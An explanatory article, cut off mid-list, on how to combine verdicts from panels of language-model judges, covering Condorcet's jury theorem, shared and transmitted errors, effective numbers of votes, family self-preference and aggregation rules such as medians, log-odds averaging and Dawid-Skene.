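# Combining the judgements of language-model judges that share their assessments

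## What are language-model judges, and how can their judgements be combined?

A language-model judge is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) asked to assess a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, a summary, some code or a whole scientific paper. The judge reads the work together with instructions, usually a list of criteria (a rubric) and sometimes a reference answer, and gives a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ computes the verdict $\hat{y}$ from the work $x$ and the supplied material $C$. The survey also covers newer judges that run code or look up documents before they decide, which helps when the text alone is not enough to reach a verdict.

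A judge's verdict may be a score on a scale, a choice of the better of two answers, or a decision to accept or reject an answer. Many judges also write out their reasons, called the rationale. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a common set-up for open-ended work is to have the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, writing a critique first and then a true-or-false verdict.

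People use language-model judges because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because automatic measures that match words against a reference answer work poorly on open-ended text. You and colleagues note that the verdicts are used to rank models, provide the reward signal for further training, and select synthetic training data. A bad verdict can therefore affect the next model through its training.

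A single judge has its own biases, though. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with human graders and found that, on one set of questions, models' scores were most inflated when they graded themselves. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had ranked it fourth. The obvious response is to ask a panel of judges about the same item and hope that the others outvote any judge that is wrong.

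### One draft, three judges and a meta-judge

Suppose a model drafts a report on the cost of replacing a city's lead water pipes. Three judges, A, B and C, read the draft separately, and each gives it a score from 1 to 10 with a rationale. A meta-judge, which is another model, reads the scores and rationales and then accepts or rejects the draft. If it rejects the draft, the drafting model uses the rationales to revise it, and the judges score the new version. This process is a pipeline, in which the output of each stage becomes the input of the next.

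Suppose judges A, B and C score a draft report 8, 7 and 4, and 6 is a pass. A and B liked the structure, but C noticed that the central cost figure does not appear in the source the report cites. A majority vote (two to one), the mean (6.3) and the median (7) all pass the draft. A rule that requires unanimity blocks it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines that rule for database code, where one bad acceptance can do serious damage. A meta-judge will pass the draft if it only counts votes, but may block it if it gives weight to C's reason. The problem with the cost figure is the fact that matters here, and it is recorded only in C's rationale, so it can't be recovered from the scores.

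*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer of machine-learning papers. One model writes five independent reviews from identical prompts. The same model then acts as the area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews, and issues a single decision. *The AI Scientist* (2024) used the same design with an older model, and found that the five reviews and the meta-review reduced the variance of the verdicts but did not change their quality. In the 2026 tests, the five-review version was the only variant that consistently improved every measure. Five samples from one model are only loosely a panel, and these two results are not enough to establish how much such a panel adds in general.

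### Who sees what

Panels differ mainly in what each judge can see. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes such groups as directed graphs, in which each model is a point and an arrow from one model to another means that the second can read the first's output. Most panels use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What each judge sees | What goes into the combination | Source of the final verdict |
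|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judging | The draft only | Labels, scores or probabilities | A fixed rule, such as majority vote or median |
| Discussion | The draft, then the other judges' verdicts and reasons, in rounds | Reasons during the rounds; labels or scores at the end | A vote, an average or a consensus |
| Sequence | The draft and what earlier judges wrote | Earlier verdicts and reasons, inside each new judgement | The last judge |
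| Meta-judge | The judges see the draft; the meta-judge sees the draft and all their verdicts | Labels, scores and reasons together | The meta-judge |

With separate judging, the combination rule (the procedure that turns several verdicts into one) has to suit the form of the verdicts. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that an average needs a proper numerical scale, a median needs only an order from low to high, and a most-votes rule needs neither. Letter grades therefore have a median but no average. If the judges state probabilities, say 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 that the pipe report is sound, a rule can average them. C's strong doubt then counts for more than it would under a most-votes rule, but the average still leaves out C's reason for it.

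In a discussion, judges also share their reasons. In the usual procedure, each model first answers alone. A program then copies the other models' answers into each model's next prompt, asks for an updated answer, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The timing of the answers affects which ones each judge sees. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried three versions. In the first, judges take turns, so later speakers see earlier answers from the same round. In the second, all the judges write at once. In the third, an extra model summarises each round for everybody.

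In a sequence, judge B reads the draft and A's verdict, and C reads the draft and both earlier verdicts. An earlier model can also pass on a rubric it wrote or a list of facts it extracted, instead of a verdict. You and colleagues see a benefit in being able to trace the final verdict back through its steps. They also see a risk of "upstream lock-in", in which a flawed rubric or extraction constrains every later judgement.

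*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) divides meta-judges into those that select the best judgement from the pool and those that write a new judgement drawing on the whole pool. A meta-judge that selects can only give the pipe report an 8, a 7 or a 4. One that writes its own judgement can give it a 2 if the missing source turns out to be worse than C thought, but it can also introduce an error that none of the three judges made.

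### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet studied majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. In the modern form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem has two conditions. Competence: every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half. Independence: whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is right. If both hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of voters $n$ and approaches certainty. The probability itself is

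$$P(n,p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that one particular set of $k$ voters is right and the rest are wrong, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sets. The sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority.

If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. With nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90.1% of the time, so many weaker judges can match a few stronger ones. If each judge is right only 50% of the time, adding judges doesn't help. Below 50%, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. At 40%, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time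 and a majority of nine only 26.7%.

An average accuracy above one half can also be misleading. Suppose 80% of drafts deserve acceptance. A judge that accepts every draft is then right 80% of the time, even though it accepts all the bad ones. A panel of such judges does no better, however many it has. Many versions of the theorem therefore require a juror to be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

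The classical theorem requires verdicts to be independent only in the sense that, once the right answer is fixed, one person's verdict gives no further clue to another's. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains that the verdicts of competent people should still correlate, because the truth influences all of them. The condition fails when judges tend to be wrong about the same things.

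A panel that meets both conditions will still split often. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time split on 48% of items. When they are unanimous they are right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, extend this to larger groups. With twenty advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet in about 61% of cases each side has at least two advisers. A split like the one over the pipe report therefore doesn't mean that the panel isn't working.

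### Shared error and transmitted error

Judges may not be independent, either because they were similar before they communicated or because they influenced each other when they did.

The resemblance is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent because no voter saw another's vote. People who vote in secret may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same way of looking at a problem, or sat in the same hot room. For language models, the likely common causes include overlapping training text, an identical prompt, and any confident false sentence in the draft. Errors that judges have in common for such reasons are called shared errors.

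Suppose that one pipe report in five contains an invented but plausible figure, and that each judge is right 20% of the time on those drafts and 95% of the time on the others. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), and the judges err independently within each type of draft. Yet a majority of three is right only 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent across all drafts. A majority of five does slightly worse, at 81.1%, and accuracy falls towards 80% as the panel grows, because a very large panel gets nearly every ordinary draft right and nearly every misleading one wrong. A unanimous verdict from three judges is right 87% of the time, compared with 98.5% under full independence. Dietrich and List prove a general result of this kind for the median rule, showing that if some situations mislead the judges, no group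 size reduces the risk of error to zero.

Transmitted error is an error that a judge makes because it has read another judge's verdict or rationale. In the earlier example, three judges are independently right 80% of the time. If B and C instead see A's verdict first, and each copies it on a random half of the drafts, they are still right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 82.4%. If they copied A every time, it would fall to 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann make this point about opinion leaders. When everyone follows the same leader, the majority is no more accurate than that leader.

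The two cases look much the same from the final votes alone. The panels are 81.5% and 82.4% accurate, and the judges in both agree unusually often. Hiding A's verdict restores the full 89.6% in the copying case but doesn't help with the invented figure, which requires a judge with different blind spots or one that looks up the source. To find out which problem a panel has, one can record every judge's verdict before and after the judges communicate. The first record contains the shared errors, and the changes between the two are the effect of communication, apart from random variation.

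That effect can be good. If A and B read C's remark about the missing source, they may correct themselves, a chance they would not have had if they had voted separately. Communication therefore helps if corrections spread more than mistakes do. Judging separately avoids the risk of spreading mistakes but keeps whatever errors the judges share. In discussions and sequences, mistakes can spread among the judges themselves, while with a meta-judge the risk arises only at the end. In the pipe-report pipeline, judges also influence one another less visibly. The draft is revised using the first round's rationales, so in the second round even judges who never see one another's scores read text shaped by their colleagues' opinions.

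### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

The early work on model panels is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old and later studies have narrowed its conclusions. However, it set the pattern for later research.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the round-by-round procedure described above in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, where they used it to answer questions rather than to judge. On arithmetic problems, three copies of ChatGPT debating for two rounds were 81.8% accurate, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion and 67.0% for one model. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%, a difference within the reported margins of error. In some cases the group reached the right answer after every copy had started with a wrong one, which no vote on the first answers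 could have achieved. Du and colleagues described the models as rather "agreeable", and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Chan and colleagues applied discussion to judging. Their judges compared two chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions, and the majority vote of human raters served as the reference label, the answer that counts as correct. Discussion raised the accuracy of ChatGPT judges from 53.8% to 60.0%, and of GPT-4 judges from 61.3% to 63.8%. The GPT-4 gain is only two more correct verdicts out of 80, so it is weak evidence that discussion helps. The judges in each group were copies of one model with different role descriptions, and the benefit disappeared when they all had the same description. Discussion has done worse in later tests. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), for instance, the most successful discussion procedure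 beat the best single answer in only 13.8% of comparisons.

Verga and colleagues, by contrast, used a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) that graded separately. They combined right-or-wrong judgements by voting and scores by averaging. They measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. On one question-answering dataset, the panel's kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4.

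The comparison somewhat overstates the panel's advantage. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, and Haiku alone had already reached 0.749. On the three sets where Verga and colleagues report kappa for every judge, the panel beat its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two and lost to it by 0.006 on the third. Most of the advantage over GPT-4 thus came from choosing small judges that suited the task, and little came from combining them. Condorcet's formula implies a larger gain from combining three independent judges, but these judges may not have been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) later found that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes.

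## How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

If the nine judges on a panel are usually wrong about the same items, the last few votes add very little. Statisticians can express this as an equivalent number of independent votes, based on how often two judges are wrong together.

### Phi and the effective number of votes

Suppose two judges assess the same items, and someone writes down a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. The phi coefficient is the correlation between the two judges' records. If the first judge is wrong on a share $a$ of the items, the second on a share $b$, and both on a share $c$, then

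$$\phi = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}.$$

The numerator is how often both judges are wrong minus how often this would happen by chance. Phi is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. In the invented example from the earlier figure, each judge is wrong on 20% of drafts. Two independent judges would both be wrong on 4%, but these two are both wrong on 13%, so phi is $(0.13 - 0.04)/0.16$, or about 0.56.

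Averaging $k$ independent votes divides their variance by $k$. If the votes are correlated, the variance falls by less, and the effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would have reduced it by the same amount:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the mean phi over all pairs of judges. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The three pipe-report judges have about 1.4 effective votes. Nine judges with a mean phi of 0.391 have $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$, and a hundred such judges would have 2.52. However large the panel grows, the number can't pass $1/\bar{\phi}$, which is 2.56 here.

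The effective number says nothing about how good the votes are. Nine judges that toss coins have nine effective votes and are useless.

### Nine judges from seven families

The 0.391 figure comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families (a family is the models of one developer). They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Two of the test sets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each item in these three sets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the reference. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each set, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement, so the samples contain many disputed items. A fourth test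 used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
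| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

The prediction for independent judges comes from a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of errors but drew its votes independently of the others. Weak judges therefore can't explain the shortfall of 8 to 22 points on the language-inference sets.

Comparing the panel with its best judge is a little unfair, because a user needs the reference labels to know which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, a user with no labels who picked a judge at random would have scored 67.5% on average, 4.5 points below the panel.

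Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable. Every judge missed the reference label on 51 items, 36 of which came from the third of the sample that people disputed most. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But disputed items don't explain the low number of effective votes. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

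Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' output more random left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli's explanation is that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. That is plausible, but the experiment compared only the models' verdicts, not their reasoning.

Kohli also tried other combination rules. Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, did worse than a majority vote on MNLI (70.7%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5%), where it closed about a tenth of the shortfall. Weighting judges by their known accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other sets. A rule that used the measured correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

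Kohli concludes that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel that contains about two. I don't think this evidence supports so strong a conclusion, because at least one judge chose the right label on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but these rules gave no good way to identify it.

### Are human panels more independent?

The same study reports that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language-inference sets, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The way Kohli obtained the human figure makes it hard to conclude that people are about twice as independent as language models.

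Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of 100 and treating them as the votes of ten interchangeable annotators. The first "annotator" can therefore be a different person on each item, so the method can't show how far any two real people share habits. Using ten human votes against nine model votes also slightly favours the humans. With nine human votes, the formula would give roughly 3.9 to 5.5.

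The reference label causes a bigger problem, because it is the majority view of the same 100 people. If the wording misleads most of them, their answer is treated as correct and their shared mistake isn't counted as an error. On AlphaNLI, which has two options, at most half of the human labels on any item can count as wrong, while all nine models can be wrong at once. If the average human error rate is 20%, the phi between sampled human labels can't exceed 0.375, however alike people are, and ten labels will always have at least 2.3 effective votes. Careless slips by individual annotators lower phi further, which makes the human labels look more independent.

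People may still be more independent than models, but a fair test would have the same identified people label every item and take the correct answers from a source other than their labels.

### Shared difficulty and shared error

Judges can also be wrong together because some items are hard for everyone. To separate this effect from other shared error, Kohli sorted the items into three bins by human disagreement and simulated independent judges within each bin. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall.

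But three bins are very coarse. Suppose each judge errs on half the items in a bin 60% of the time and on the other half 10% of the time, and the judges are otherwise independent. Their errors within the bin will still have a phi of about 0.27, entirely because the bin mixes easier and harder items. With ten bins, the explained share of the MNLI shortfall doubled to 13.5%, and between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained across the datasets. Finer bins might explain more, and human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for a language model, so the explained share is best read as a minimum.

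The shortfall in accuracy is real whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Items that are hard for every judge require more capable judges or more information, while habits that only some models share require a different mix of judges.

### What the effective number leaves out

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models checked product descriptions at Amazon, each with three different prompts, for a total of 21 judges. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes, close to Kohli's figure. Yet the majority verdict was right on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Two annotators later checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none.

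The way the reference labels were made somewhat favoured the panel. Each item came with a label from the program that generated it. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review, which happened for 88.9% of items. A judge that correctly dissented on one of those items was marked wrong. An audit suggests that about 2.4% of the accepted labels are mistaken, or 2.1% of the whole set. Correcting them would lower the panel's score to about 93%. The best judge's score could rise or fall, so the panel's three-point lead might disappear.

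Another reason phi can't determine how well a panel will do is that panels with the same pairwise correlations can have different majority error rates. For example, three judges might each be wrong on 20% of items, with a phi of zero for every pair. Each pair is then wrong together on 4% of items. If the three judges are never all wrong on the same item, the majority is wrong on 12% of items. If all three are wrong together on 4% of items, the most these figures allow, the majority is wrong on only 4%, because no two judges are wrong together on any other item.

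Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model fails at once. That rate matters because no vote or other rule that selects one of the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong. Chen measured it for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as they answered questions rather than judged answers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicts.

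The question format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen compared 52 models on a multiple-choice science test and found no question among the 130 that all of them got wrong. When the options were removed, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions from that test wrong. With options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to guess right.

Chen also found that voting often hurts when the models differ in quality. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15, a majority vote did worse than the group's best member by 2 points on an easy mix of questions and by 10 points on a hard set. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that voting will help. Kohli's judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate on MNLI, and their vote gained almost nothing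 over the best of them.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Phi depends only on whether each judge was wrong. On a question with several options, it also matters whether two judges chose the same wrong answer, because their votes combine only if they did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

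Random choice is a weak baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting and even two strangers would tend to pick the same one. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the overall level of agreement. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On the smaller one, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. Accuracy mattered more there, and more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes.

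In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without a key. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, they still found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen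 model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause of shared errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models reproduce factual errors from their training text. Two models trained on the same false statement may both repeat it. Later training removes some common misconceptions, so the finished models may share fewer errors than the overlap in their data suggests.

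Developers also use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this may lead models to express confidence in similar ways, and lists similar architecture as another possible cause. It reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. When something unexpected happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, and two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

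In an analysis they describe as preliminary, Goel and colleagues looked more directly for causes of the trend towards similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so this stage of training may contribute. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not clearly make models more diverse.

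Capability may matter partly because mistakes in the answer key make up more of models' apparent errors as the models improve. If 2% of the key is wrong, two perfect models will be marked wrong on the same 2% of questions, and their phi will be 1. None of these studies trains models that differ in only one respect, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

### Judges and their own families

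A judge may also favour text from its own model family, which is a problem if a panel ranks models. This preference is easy to mismeasure, because a judge from a strong family will often be right to prefer that family's answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. For example, they tested whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges.

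Over 9,312 judgements, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adding human ratings of quality to the analysis did not shrink this preference. The simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased. That method mostly measured which family wrote better answers.

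Judges assigned each word or word fragment about twice as high a probability in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated preference for their own family's answers by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. Replacing a panel balanced across the families with one of a different make-up changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes.

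Mixing families is therefore sensible when judges rank models, but it does much less to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the mean phi was about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and 0.39 for the rest. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude and Gemini, which are from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges had.

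Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why even a real fall in correlation may achieve little. Rearranging the definition of phi gives the share of false claims that two judges both accept:

$$c = ab + \phi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts. If both are 20% and phi is 0.4, both judges accept the same 10.4% of false claims. Lowering phi to 0.3 reduces this to 8.8%, while keeping phi at 0.4 and lowering $a$ and $b$ to 15% reduces it to 7.4%. Replacing a judge with one that is more diverse but less accurate can easily increase the share of false claims that both accept.

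Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgement from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Unanimous acceptance of false claims

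Many pipelines ask for a second look only when the judges disagree, so they miss any false claim that every judge accepts. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often this happens. They changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements, then asked three small models from different families whether the result was true. They counted only the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, to exclude those that were too hard even for a stronger model.

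The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a changed number, 3.13 times as many as their individual error rates would predict if the judges erred independently. For claims with a changed name, the ratio was 18.13, but the judges unanimously accepted only 3.1% of them. Someone deciding whether to trust a panel therefore needs to know the rate of unanimous errors as well as the ratio.

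When the same judges received a trusted reference text with each claim, they no longer unanimously accepted any of these false claims. This test was easy because each false claim differed from its reference by a single detail. In a test of 190 false scientific claims, with ordinary research abstracts as references, the number accepted unanimously still fell from 10 to zero. The judges' errors remained somewhat correlated, so the references helped mainly by making each judge more accurate.

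Larger models did not solve the problem. A panel of three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters judged the same 190 scientific claims without references. The panel unanimously accepted 21, about twice as many as the small models had, and a majority of it accepted 44. When Zhou and Lin had the panel check each accepted claim against the full abstract, that number fell to 2.

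## Which rule best combines judgements made separately?

When there is no trusted text to check a claim against, the judges' verdicts are the only evidence, and no rule for combining them is best for every panel. Elaborate rules do best when some judges are clearly worse than others, or when the judges' shared errors leave a recognisable pattern in their votes. But they need more data than a simple vote and rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

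### Votes, means and medians

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight and treats a wrong acceptance like a wrong rejection. This works well if the judges are independent, equally accurate and equally prone to both mistakes, but badly if they share a bias. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that too often accepted invalid outputs. A majority vote lowered the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting an output whenever at least four judges called it invalid lowered it to 2.8%. A statistical correction fitted to human labels lowered it to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours.

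There are several ways to combine stated probabilities. Suppose three judges put the probability that the pipe report is sound at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.73 and the median is 0.70. Another option is to average the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the result back into a probability:

$$\bar p=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

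The three log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. Their average is 1.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76.

The log-odds mean can be higher than the plain mean because it gives more influence to judges whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.91. This is sensible if such extreme probabilities are justified, but it lets one overconfident judge override the rest. If two judges give 0.8 and a third gives 0.001, the plain mean is 0.53, the median is 0.80 and the log-odds mean is only 0.20.

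None of these averages can exceed the highest individual probability, so they are too cautious if each judge has separate evidence. In that case, starting from even odds, the right calculation is to multiply the judges' odds. For 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 this gives $1.5 \times 2.33 \times 9 = 31.5$, or a probability of 0.97. Averaging makes more sense if the judges have noisy readings of the same evidence. Most panels of language models probably fall between these two cases.

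### When one judge fails badly

Suppose judges A and B score the pipe report 8 and 7, but judge C's reply is garbled and the program records a 0. The mean falls to 5, below the pass mark of 6, while the median is 7. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) argues that failures like this make the mean a poor default. Across 13 judges, the program failed to read 0.6% of replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge.

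If judge $i$ fails on a share $\alpha_i$ of items and then gives an average score of $\mu_i$, while the true score is $y$, the mean of $N$ judges is off by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i-y)$$

on average. Adding judges that fail equally often in the same direction doesn't reduce this error. Acharya and colleagues also prove that the error has no upper limit, however large the panel. That holds only if the program accepts scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, one judge in three can move the mean by at most 1.3 points.

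They recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. When judges score several criteria at once, the geometric median can also give less weight to a judge's set of scores when the combination is unusual, even if each score looks plausible alone.

Acharya and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the judges' scores with bad ones. When they set 30% of the judges' score sheets to random extremes, a panel of three small judges had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When the bad scores were far outside the scale, the mean's error was up to 540 times as large, but a simple range check would have caught most of those scores. With no scores replaced, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, which is a small increase given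 the protection it offers.

The median's protection against faulty judges depends on most of the panel working properly. If two of three judges fail in the same way, the median is wrong too.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

If the judges' accuracies are known, better judges can have more influence. Let $\pi$ be the share of reports that are sound, $\alpha_j$ the probability that judge $j$ accepts a sound report, and $\beta_j$ the probability that it rejects an unsound one. If the judges err independently, then

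$$\ln\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{votes})}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{\text{accepting}}\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\beta_j}-\sum_{\text{rejecting}}\ln\frac{\beta_j}{1-\alpha_j}.$$

If a judge is right with probability $p$ on both sound and unsound reports, its vote multiplies the odds of its answer by $p/(1-p)$. Suppose half of all reports are sound. A judge with 90% accuracy says that a report is sound, and two judges with 60% accuracy say that it isn't. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and the other two give $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ to 1 against. The combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour, so the report is probably sound even though the majority rejected it.

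The formula also explains why a few objections can outweigh many acceptances. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of sound reports but also 60% of unsound ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds of soundness by only 1.6, while its rejection divides them by 8. With 14 independent judges like this, three rejections are enough to reject a report, close to the four that worked for AICET.

But the formula counts the same evidence twice when judges aren't independent. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy answers yes, while two exact copies of a judge with 70% accuracy answer no. Counting the copies separately gives odds of 4 to 1 for yes and $2.33 \times 2.33 = 5.4$ to 1 for no, so the combined answer is no. But the second copy adds no information, and counting the copies once gives odds of 4 to 1 for yes and 2.33 to 1 for no, so the answer should be yes.

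### Estimating accuracy without labels

Finding out how accurate the judges are normally requires items with known answers. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979 for human observers, estimates the judges' accuracies and the answers together from the votes alone. It starts with a provisional answer for every item, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the provisional answers as correct and count how often each judge gives each verdict on each kind of item. This gives a table of error rates for every judge, along with the overall share of each answer.
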